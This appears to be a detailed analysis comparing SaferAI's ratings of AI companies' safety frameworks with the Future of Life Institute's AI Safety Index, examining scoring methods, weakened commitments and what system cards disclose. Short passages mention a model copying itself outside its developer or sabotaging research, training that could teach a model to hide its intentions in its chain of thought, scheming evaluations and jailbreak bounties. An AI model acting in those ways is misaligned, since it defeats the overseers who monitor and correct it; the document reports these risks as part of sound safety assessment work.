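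The review makes it less likely that two companies get different scores for the same sentence. But only one person gave each criterion its first score, and the reviewers could see that score, so the process doesn't show how closely a separate team's scores would have matched.

Raters can disagree about even a single phrase. Google DeepMind writes that it may update its safety arguments and safeguards "if deemed necessary" by its post-release monitoring. SaferAI cites this phrase as an example of the discretionary language that lowered the company's score, but it also quotes the same passage to explain why Google DeepMind got 75%, the highest score of any company, for monitoring whether safeguards still work. Both judgements are possible because Google DeepMind was more explicit about the subject than its competitors but still promised little. A stricter rater could reasonably have given it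 25%. SaferAI publishes its reasons, so readers can see where they would have scored differently.

### Results in the four dimensions

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores here come from its paper on the twelve frameworks, which assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In the table, the peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

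| Dimension | Best company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Total | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on risk governance. If that dimension were removed and the other three were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%.

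**Risk identification.** Most companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, typically biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They say little about how they would discover other dangers. No company scored above 10% on finding unknown risks, and most scored 0%. This matters because developers cannot fully predict what their technology will be able to do. A company could commit to looking for unknown risks today, as OpenAI did in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which provided for a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk. The later version dropped this provision. Meta, a partial exception, got 50% for describing regular exercises to look for new threats after release, although it did not specify their frequency or format.

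Companies were better at explaining how a known danger might lead to harm. Meta and xAI scored highest on this, at 41% and 31%. xAI sets out five concrete steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI, which SaferAI considers the best published example. But no company publishes estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios are.

**Risk analysis and evaluation.** Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities are described in words, such as "meaningful uplift", and companies don't say how much uplift is meaningful. Thresholds for safeguards are vaguer still. No company scored above 10% for stating in numbers how well its protections against misuse have to work. Stein-Perlman found a similar lack of stated cut-offs in 2025 system cards.

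SaferAI gives three different figures for the peer ceiling in risk analysis: 39% in its results, 28% in its discussion of them and 30% in its detailed scoring table. The peer ceiling for the total changes accordingly, from 54% to 51% or 52%. The correct figure for risk analysis is 39%, because the best scores on its two parts are 23% for setting a tolerance and 48% for putting it into practice, weighted at 35% and 65%. The 28% is the same as OpenAI's score for the whole dimension, and the 30% is the same as Meta's score in the detailed table. SaferAI therefore seems to have used the best single company's score in those two places instead of combining the best scores on each part. At 39%, risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling of the four dimensions, but the gap between the median and the ceiling is 22 percentage points, twice as large as it would be with the discussion's figure of 28%.

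The detailed table also has slightly different scores for individual companies. Its totals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind match those SaferAI released in July 2025, so parts of it probably date from an earlier round of scoring. In that table, Meta scores highest on risk analysis and OpenAI second. A lead of two or three points in one dimension is therefore too small to mean much.

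**Risk treatment.** Companies describe security against theft in more detail than protection against misuse. Amazon scored highest on security, at 74%, with nearly three pages that name particular encryption standards, while xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 0%. The highest score for protection against misuse was 40%. The weakest area was protection against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, where the median score was 6%. In this area, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly describe research they intend to do or ways a safe model would behave. These descriptions give outsiders nothing to check, though they may be honest, since researchers have not settled which measures work.

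All twelve companies scored 0% on another criterion because none commits to letting outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression. When a system card summarises external testing in a sentence or two, the framework therefore gives readers no assurance that the testers agreed with the summary.

**Risk governance.** The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest here because different companies have different pieces of a good system. Anthropic got 75% for having an executive responsible for its scaling policy, while nine companies got 0% on this criterion. OpenAI and Naver got 90% for giving a board committee a role in risk decisions. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, got 90% both for its risk committee of senior managers and for promising annual external audits. Anthropic also commits to outside reviews about once a year,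 but they cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduced the risk.

### Whether higher scores are realistic

SaferAI argues that companies could do much better without inventing anything, because a company that copied its competitors' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. This is a reply to the complaint that comparing a young industry with nuclear power is unfair. The reply is convincing for governance, because banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors.

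It is less convincing as a forecast of what companies can carry out. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. These five may have something to learn from the others, but a company whose models are far from dangerous can also promise strict measures easily, because it does not expect to have to apply them soon. SaferAI mentions both explanations, but its scores do not show which is right.

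Companies also have a reason to keep their promises flexible. A framework can serve as a working plan that a company revises as it learns, and a rigid threshold chosen too early could require expensive safeguards for a harmless model or none for a dangerous one. However, this flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its plan. SaferAI doesn't say which purpose a framework should serve, but it deducts points for discretionary language, so in practice its scores measure how well a framework works as a promise to outsiders.

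The conflict is sharpest where companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. The companies argue that a careful developer would otherwise lose ground to a careless one without making the world safer. But if every company reasons this way, all of them can justify lowering their standards as soon as one does.

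### Revisions that weakened commitments

SaferAI records the wording behind each score, so it can also trace the effects when a company rewrites its framework, as xAI and Google DeepMind did during the assessment.

In its draft safety framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August 2025 version, it says only that it may give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also committed in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but the August version says "may notify". xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

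Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision removed details that outsiders could have checked. One threshold for AI research had been a substantial acceleration of progress, for example a doubling, over the 2020 to 2024 rate. The new wording refers to "historical rates" and gives no number. The company also replaced two thresholds for cyberattacks with one less precise definition. Where the framework had named the three councils that oversee the company's decisions, it now refers to an "appropriate governance function". The company also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

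SaferAI lowered several scores in response, but the totals hardly moved and so don't show most of the changes. Google DeepMind's total was 20% both in July 2025, before the revision, and in the paper, either because the losses were too small to show after rounding or because gains elsewhere cancelled them out. xAI's total fell from 18% to 16%.

The weights make this likely to happen again. A policy of halting development when safeguards are inadequate counts for 3.25% of the total score (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20). SaferAI gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 50% on this item. If that fell to zero, Anthropic's total would drop by only 1.6 points, even though many people would consider a commitment to halt development the most important one in the document.

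In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI treats this case differently from the other two because Anthropic published a long explanation. Outsiders can use an explanation to judge whether a company has learned something or is giving way to commercial pressure, which they cannot do if the company changes the wording without saying why. The reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index were less forgiving. Axios reports that they called the weakened pledges at Anthropic and three competitors "moving the goalposts" and said that such changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

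### Promises compared with system cards

SaferAI notes that its scores can mislead, because a company may manage risk well but write little about it, or write an impressive framework and not follow it. xAI is an example of the second problem. It scored 75% on the criterion for committing to keep the public informed of its risk assessments, tying with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score. But it released Grok 4 without a system card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations.

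By contrast, Google DeepMind got 25% on the same criterion because it names the capabilities it tracks but doesn't commit to publishing system cards. It still publishes them, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave xAI a D-. SaferAI's totals for Google DeepMind and xAI are much closer, at 20% and 16%.

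The grades rest on later evidence than SaferAI's scores and depend partly on disclosure, so they measure practice imperfectly. Two companies are also too few to show how often framework scores mislead. The scores can also mislead about companies with higher totals. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for its account of how to elicit a model's full ability, but OpenAI allowed its models only one try per task in its tests of AI research skill, which Stein-Perlman criticised as weak elicitation.

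A framework can also score well when the company follows it but the process it describes is poor. SaferAI checks whether a company has capability thresholds, not whether they are low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. It gives credit for an external audit without examining the auditor's skill or independence. To judge the quality of thresholds and audits, SaferAI would need internal documents and evidence of how the safeguards perform.

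SaferAI defends its ratings by saying it chose practices that companies ought to describe in public. On this view, a low score is a fair criticism of the framework even if the company does more in private, since outsiders cannot rely on safeguards they don't know about. This is reasonable as long as readers treat the score as a rating of the document. The system card is one of the few places where they can check whether the company did what it promised.

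### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 ratings

SaferAI's first ratings, released in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5. SaferAI called a company's risk management strong only if it scored above 4, and no company came close. In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Chow described xAI as the worst offender. In the next ratings, released in July 2025, no company did better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than before, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place.

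SaferAI changed both its evidence and its scale between 2024 and 2025, so the fall in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores doesn't necessarily mean that they became less careful. In 2024 SaferAI counted all public documents, including system cards and research papers, and in 2025 it counted only frameworks. A company could therefore lose points it had earned for published research without changing anything it did. Multiplying the old scores by 20 would turn them into percentages, but they would still be based on a different set of documents. SaferAI would have to score the 2024 frameworks again by the 2025 method to find out how much of the fall came from the companies themselves.

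SaferAI says it keeps the newer method fixed to track companies over time. This makes later comparisons more reliable, as long as a company's commitments stay in the document SaferAI rates. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI kept rating the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. If Anthropic moved a commitment from the scaling policy to the compliance framework, its score could fall even though the commitment was still in force.

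## What the AI Safety Index takes from system cards

The AI Safety Index relies on system cards, which SaferAI leaves out of its ratings. Staff at the Future of Life Institute copy facts from each company's card into tables for the grading panel. The institute calls these tables grading sheets and publishes them with its report, so readers can see the information the panel received.

The sheet for the Risk Assessment domain draws most directly on system cards. It covers one model from each of nine companies and has six indicators. Three concern a company's own testing (dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and uplift trials), and three concern work by outsiders (independent review, external testing and bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws).

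The sheet covers one model per company, so it can be out of date before the panel sees it. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, six days before the evidence cut-off, but the sheet covers Opus 4.7. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of a later Anthropic decision, reports that the newer card introduced a test of RNA design relevant to novel biological weapons. The panel's sheet does not include that test.

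In April 2026 the institute also sent the companies a survey of about 35 questions to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered at least some of the questions. Staff added relevant answers to the sheets, and the panel also received the survey responses.

### Biology and chemistry in five system cards

The indicator on dangerous capability evaluations has five rows: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. In each row, staff record what each company decided under its safety framework, its reasons, the tests it ran and its methods, usually with page numbers. Five companies published details of their biology and chemistry tests, and the cited pages total about 45. The table condenses the biology and chemistry row further.

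| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Muse Spark (Meta) | Grok 4.1 (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Needs strong safeguards; below the threshold for novel weapons | High, below Critical | Below the first threshold and its early warning level | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | No risk level given |
| Reason | Good at combining published work, weak at new approaches | Below preset scores on laboratory and design tasks | Accurate, but not new or complete enough at critical stages | Results too high to rule out serious help to an attacker | None given; results similar to Grok 4 |
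| Tests | Attempts by experts to get dangerous help, virology tasks, evading DNA screening, sequence design | Virology and laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design, outside tests | Question sets, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, a laboratory trial with earlier models, outside tests | Scientific knowledge, laboratory debugging, multi-step science tasks | Questions on biology, laboratory protocols, papers, cloning and chemistry |
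| Methods | Tools; versions trained not to refuse; expert scoring | Tools; several pre-release versions; comparison with PhD-level experts | A mode with longer reasoning; conversations over several turns; comparison with web search | A version trained not to refuse; no external tools in sensitive tests | Some text-only question sets; comparison with people and other models |
| Same version released? | Yes | Yes | No, modified after testing | Yes | Not stated |

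Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all treat their models as possibly dangerous, so the safety of a release depends on the safeguards. Meta says its safeguards reduce the risk from high to moderate or lower. However, the row mostly covers tests of what the models can do. It omits what Meta's safeguards are and how well they worked, which a reviewer would need to know to judge Meta's decision.

Google DeepMind instead argues that its model lacks the capability. It gave a similar reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which Stein-Perlman criticised because the card had no details of the open-ended testing behind it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute's staff took most of the details from a longer report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest from one page of the 3.1 Pro card.

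Anthropic and OpenAI made similar decisions about newer models after the cut-off. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* again rates the company's models High for biology and chemistry.

Anthropic's entry gives the most detailed reasons. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4.7. They found that the model did not anticipate problems, gave too little detail in protocols and was overconfident about whether steps would work. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.7 did worse than Claude Mythos Preview on both sequence design tasks. This supports the decision only if Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel weapons, and the row does not include that information.

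OpenAI's reason is more precise than those it gave in 2025, when it did not say what score would have changed its mind about o3. For GPT-5.5, it set numerical thresholds in advance on the tasks most relevant to the Critical level, and the model scored below them. But the staff did not copy the thresholds into the sheet.

The biology row contains no scores for any of the five models. For example, staff recorded that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on one of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests, but they didn't record GPT-5.5's score.

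The lists of tests are also uneven. One of the three items listed for Meta, "Dual-Use: Overall Interpretation", is a discussion of results, not a test. Meta said it had direct evidence of high-risk capabilities, and staff mention a set of "High-Risk Bottlenecks" tasks under elicitation. The biology row omits those tasks, although they seem to be among the tests that mattered most to Meta's decision.

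Staff also left out a caveat about which product the results apply to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company generally treats the results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that gives the same model more computation per answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the setting could make a material difference. Extra computation can raise a model's scores, so a reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI tested Pro separately on biology.

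### Whether the released version was the tested one

A developer can change a model between its last safety tests and its release. If the change is large enough, the test results no longer describe the released model. System cards do not always report whether this happened, so the survey includes a question about it.

Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model but described all the changes in its documentation. Staff copied this answer into the sheet but left out the company's explanation, which said that the changes were very minor and that the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. The company also pointed to its fuller reports on new flagship models, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. A report on an earlier model could not have described later changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the explanation contradicts the answer. The changes may well have been harmless, but the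 sheet lists them as disclosed even though Google DeepMind said they were not in the card.

The published survey also has a copying error. OpenAI's answer to the same question is identical to Google DeepMind's and refers to "3.1 Pro", which is a Google model. In the grading sheet, staff recorded that OpenAI had released the version it tested. They may have had OpenAI's real answer, but readers cannot check this from the appendix.

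### The other four risk areas

The cybersecurity row includes results for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 96% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and got about five hours into a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute estimated would take a person more than ten hours. Anthropic said the newest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind.

It is unclear how Anthropic scored its Cybench attempts. In one place staff describe the score as the success rate on a single attempt, but in another they say a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded within ten attempts. The second method can give a much higher score.

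Some findings are recorded too briefly to understand. Under scheming and misalignment, staff noted a "CoT-supervision bug, 7.8%" in Claude's training. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try not to train a model on how this reasoning looks, because the model could learn to hide its intentions. Such a bug could make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence about alignment. Staff did not explain on the sheet what the 7.8% refers to, and the page reference for the entry is incomplete.

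In the manipulation row, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have full entries. Staff wrote "Not Mentioned" for OpenAI and Meta, and put xAI's tests of deception and flattery under misalignment. In its summary, the panel criticises Meta but not OpenAI for omitting manipulation, and two reviewers described OpenAI's coverage of risks as the broadest. OpenAI ran many tests in the areas it covered, and used more outside testers than Anthropic. But across the sheet's five areas, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one more entry than OpenAI.

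### Elicitation

Staff list the elicitation techniques a company reported, with examples. These techniques include giving a model more time or attempts, providing tools, and testing versions trained not to refuse. OpenAI and Meta reported all three, while staff found only the last for xAI.

The sheet does not show how much any technique improved the results. In every risk area, Google DeepMind gets credit for using Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, but according to the cybersecurity row, the model did significantly worse with it. Google DeepMind tested both ways in that area, so it would have seen the higher score. In biology, the staff mention only Deep Think, so a reviewer cannot tell whether it helped or hurt.

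Stein-Perlman found weak elicitation in earlier cards by comparing a company's score with the score another team got from the same model. The sheet has no such comparisons. It defines the indicator in terms of how clearly a company explains its methods, so a company can do well by describing poor elicitation in detail.

The survey also asks whether companies trained a model specifically to do dangerous tasks, to see how capable a determined person could make it. The elicitation entries do not cover this technique. OpenAI said it had not done this training for GPT-5.5, but had done it for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It argued that a version trained not to refuse is enough when customers cannot download the model. This is reasonable as long as nobody steals the model, since a thief could train it further, just as users of an open-weight model can.

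### Uplift trials

The panel found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model in the sheet. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Each company's entry in the uplift row is either "Not Mentioned" or a note that its trials used an earlier model. Anthropic had run two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its card for GPT-5.

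Google DeepMind's entry in the biology row seems to contradict the panel because it lists early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories among the tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the uplift row, Panoplia randomly assigned novices to work on laboratory tasks from a biological threat scenario with either language models or only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not 3.1 Pro, which explains the apparent contradiction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped pay for it.

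The panel's finding is therefore correct, but it leaves out that Google DeepMind used a real trial as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much Gemini improved between the two versions. If 2.5 Pro gave novices little help, a much better model might still help them, but if it helped them a lot, the trial would be a reason for concern about 3.1 Pro as well.

The sheet does not give the trial's result, so a reviewer cannot evaluate either possibility. The same is true of Anthropic's two trials, for which the sheet lists only the participants and what they did.

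Google DeepMind also ran a controlled experiment on how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could change people's beliefs, compared with a baseline without AI. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 3.6. For example, if 20% of people changed their minds in the baseline, that ratio would mean about 47% did so with the model. The experiment was not an uplift trial and belongs in the manipulation row, where staff put it, because the model was used to influence the participants, not to help them.

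Companies may have practical reasons for skipping trials. A laboratory trial takes much longer than an automated test, and developers now release new models every few months or more often. A trial on a slightly older model is a sensible compromise if the company shows that the new one is not much more capable, but the sheet has no place to record that argument.

### Independent review

The indicator for independent review records whether a company hired outsiders to check its own tests, including whether the results are accurate and how the company interpreted them. This differs from external testing, in which outsiders run their own tests. All nine entries for this indicator are "Not Mentioned".

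The row describes the flagship models' cards, so it can miss reviews of other documents. For example, it omits METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The panel allows for exceptions in its summary, writing that "almost no company" gets a genuinely independent review.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the outcome. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. These audits will show whether a company followed its safety framework and the law's other requirements, but not necessarily whether its biology tests were any good.

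### External testing

Staff relied heavily on the survey for this indicator. System cards usually name the outside testers and summarise some findings, but include little about the terms of the work. The survey covers who pays the testers, what access they get, how long they have and who controls publication.

OpenAI gave the most detailed answers. No outside tester of GPT-5.5 had continuous access for more than about three weeks. Some testers used versions trained not to refuse, and some could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers but says payment never depends on the result. It reported no financial ties with METR or the US and UK government institutes, but did not say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, the three other organisations it listed.

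OpenAI also explained that testers can publish results from testing a model after release, but need approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what appears in their own system cards. Anthropic lets testers publish after it has reviewed their work and possibly removed parts of it.

Anthropic skipped the questions about payment, access and timing. Index staff filled in some details about access from Anthropic's system card and wrote that the rest was not specified. The card named only the UK AI Security Institute, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". Meta named eight testers or advisers but did not say whether they could publish.

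Each company's external testing entry mostly describes these arrangements and omits what the testers found. Some findings appear under other indicators, where, for example, staff quote Apollo Research's conclusion that GPT-5.5 did not pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. To see whether outsiders agreed with a company, a reviewer would have to collect such findings from several rows.

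### Testing before internal use

A developer's own staff often use a model widely before customers do. OpenAI explained in its survey answers that this matters because a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might be able to copy itself outside the company or sabotage research. OpenAI uses another AI model to monitor its internal coding agents for signs of such behavior.

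OpenAI also said that outsiders had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad use inside the company. The panel cited this as evidence that companies pay too little attention to internal deployment, and said that only OpenAI had disclosed the timing. That last claim is wrong, because Meta also answered the question and said that its external tests came before broad internal use, a better practice that the panel's summary does not mention.

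OpenAI's frank answer drew specific criticism, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew none on this point after leaving the question blank. A company that expects the same treatment might not answer next time.

The institute is also partly responsible for the thin evidence. Its definition of dangerous capability evaluations focuses on tests before public release because companies disclose so little about internal use. The Index has an indicator on internal monitoring, but it counts toward the Existential Safety grade, not the Risk Assessment grade.

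### Bug bounties

For bug bounties, staff record what a program covers, who can take part, how much it pays and what participants may publish. The indicator is mainly about flaws in a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, so ordinary software bugs matter less.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products and lets researchers decide when to publish, but expects them to give notice.

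Meta's bug bounty program pays up to $30,000, but staff recorded that it covers Meta AI only for privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. Elsewhere in the report, the institute praises Meta because its bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but nothing in the sheet supports this. xAI's program explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety.

Staff did not record how many people took part, how many jailbreaks they found or whether the company fixed them. An unclaimed bounty could mean that the safeguards are strong or that few skilled people tried, and the size of the reward cannot show which.

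### Companies with empty entries

For DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, every entry on dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials and independent review reads "Not Mentioned". Staff found no public mention of external testing and no public bug bounty. None of the three companies answered the survey, and all received an F for Risk Assessment.

The survey can sometimes show whether "Not Mentioned" means that a company ran no tests or only that it did not publish them. Z.ai, which also got an F, told the institute that it had not commissioned any external testing. Without that answer, its entries on external testing would have been as empty as the others. Z.ai also has a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but staff noted that it had reported this as a measure of ability and not as part of a risk assessment.

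The institute gives the panel a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies may follow government standards instead of publishing their own commitments. At the time, no binding national rule in China covered the most severe risks of advanced AI. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons and self-replication among possible dangers but requires detailed tests only for cyberattacks. This may explain some of the silence from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but not Mistral's, since Mistral is French and the EU's Code of Practice calls for tests of such risks.

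The missing tests matter more for DeepSeek and Mistral because they release their best models with open weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. But outsiders can also test such models without the company's permission. The sheet for another domain, Current Harms, includes a benchmark of how models respond to hazardous virology questions. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral both scored 100, the worst possible score, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, so a company with detailed entries on biology may still have a model that does not refuse such questions.

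### A narrow definition of danger

One reviewer wrote that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. The reviewer thought the usual list was out of touch with real harm, including deaths. Another criticism was that companies could use their tests to present their products as safer than others when the largest risks differed only marginally.

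The first criticism has some merit. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and no uplift trial or hacking test would detect that danger. Companies can reply that they designed these tests for rare disasters and handle everyday harm separately. But a card that starts with biological weapons can lead readers to think such weapons are the main danger.

Staff chose the five rows of the Risk Assessment sheet, and none of them covers harm to a model's own users. In the survey, OpenAI described new tests for mental health and self-harm, in which a simulated user keeps responding to the model over a long conversation. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, but a reviewer who read only the sheet would conclude that it had not tested for this kind of harm.

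### Whether reviewers can see a weak argument

A reviewer would need the cut-off, the model's score and some evidence of good elicitation to repeat Stein-Perlman's check of a company's reasoning. The biology row gives neither the cut-off nor the score for any of the five models, so a reviewer can see that a company ran a test and what it concluded, but can't check whether the conclusion follows.

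The sheet is more useful when a company admits a weakness and staff copy the admission. In the row on AI research, they recorded that Anthropic decided whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold by relying on a measure of how fast its models were improving and an executive's judgement that the model could not replace the company's researchers, rather than on its task-based tests. They also recorded that Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks in its main test because those two needed internet access. A reviewer could question both decisions without opening either card.

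The panel commented mostly on things that are easy to see in such a table, including missing uplift trials, missing audits, the number of outside testers and xAI's lack of data on AI research. No comment in the published summary disputes a particular score or cut-off, but the summary quotes only parts of what the reviewers wrote, so some may have done so elsewhere in their reviews.

Reviewers could also follow the page references and read the cards, and several are specialists who may have known them already. The institute does not report how many read the cards. Under its grading scale, reviewers have to judge the validity of the tests, which they could hardly do from the sheet alone. An outside review of a single decision, such as MCNAIR's, can cover the evidence at length, but nobody could easily do this for nine companies and five kinds of risk twice a year.

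## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

After receiving the grading sheets and survey answers, each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in one or more domains. The Future of Life Institute averages these grades to get the scores and rankings. Seven people graded the July 2026 edition, including machine learning professors, governance researchers and the founder of a youth advocacy group. The institute says they all volunteered.

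### How the averaging works

Reviewers grade only the domains in their own field. Each grading sheet includes a scale with absolute standards, so all nine companies could get an A, or all could get an F. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer of Risk Assessment can treat uplift trials as the most important item while another almost ignores them. The sheets include laws as background, not as an official rubric.

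The institute then converts the letter grades into numbers on the US grade point average scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Suppose three reviewers give a company B-, C+ and C for Risk Assessment. Its domain score is (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.33, which contributes 2.33 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.39 to its overall score. If the third reviewer had given a B instead of a C, the overall score would be about 0.06 higher. With seven reviewers in the domain, the same change would add only about 0.02, so each reviewer has more influence in domains with fewer reviewers.

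For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain. The panel had ten days to grade eight companies. In its July 2026 methodology, the institute does not mention the three-reviewer minimum or how many people graded each domain.

### How much Risk Assessment counts

Risk Assessment, the domain that draws most on system cards, makes up one sixth of the overall score. A change of one full letter in that domain, such as from a C to a B, therefore changes the overall score by about 0.17. Even if Mistral had earned an A for Risk Assessment instead of an F, its overall score would have risen only from 0.33 to at most 1.0, which is a D.

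xAI shows how other domains can outweigh a company's testing. It got a D- for Risk Assessment, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got an F, but it ranks below both of them overall. The table gives the three companies' grades from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute, with the value of each letter in brackets.

| Domain | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D- (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) |
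| Current Harms | F (0) | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Safety Frameworks | D (1.0) | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Information Sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Published overall score | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Based on the letter grades, xAI's better grade for Risk Assessment adds about 0.12 points to its overall score, but its F for Current Harms lowers that score by about 0.28 points compared with either competitor. xAI would have to gain about 1.4 points in Risk Assessment to catch Z.ai through that domain alone. That would raise its Risk Assessment grade from a D- to a C or C+, roughly level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

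The result is reasonable for an index that covers more than catastrophic risk. In Current Harms, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexualised images, including images of minors, and found that Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than they had expected. But xAI had published tests of dangerous capabilities and the other two had not, so the Risk Assessment grades are a better guide than the overall ranking to which companies test their models.

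The institute also chose to weight the domains equally, at one sixth each. Reviewers can treat one indicator as far more important than another in the same domain, but they cannot make preparing for extreme risks count for more than sharing information.

### Letters are rounded down

The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a C+ for its overall score of 2.66, although that score is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). The institute appears to treat each grade's value as a minimum, so a company needs at least 2.7 for a B-. All 24 overall grades in the last three editions fit this rule. In December 2025, for example, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and got a D-, just short of the 1.0 needed for a D. In July 2025, Z.ai scored 0.62 and got an F.

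The next table compares the published grades for July 2026 with the grades companies would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
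| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If the AI Safety Index used ordinary rounding instead of rounding down, six of the nine grades would be higher. Only Mistral would fail, instead of three companies, and the institute could no longer say that nobody scored above a C+. Rounding down is a legitimate convention, and the institute describes the values as grade boundaries. But two of its most quotable findings depend on rounding down, and the institute doesn't explain the rule to readers who might expect ordinary rounding.

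The institute seems to round domain grades down too. Meta's six letters average 1.05, but its published overall score is 1.32. If the institute had given Meta the nearest letter in each domain, the overall score could be at most about 1.26. All nine companies have overall scores above the average of their letters, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. This would happen if the institute averaged the exact domain scores and rounded them down only for display.

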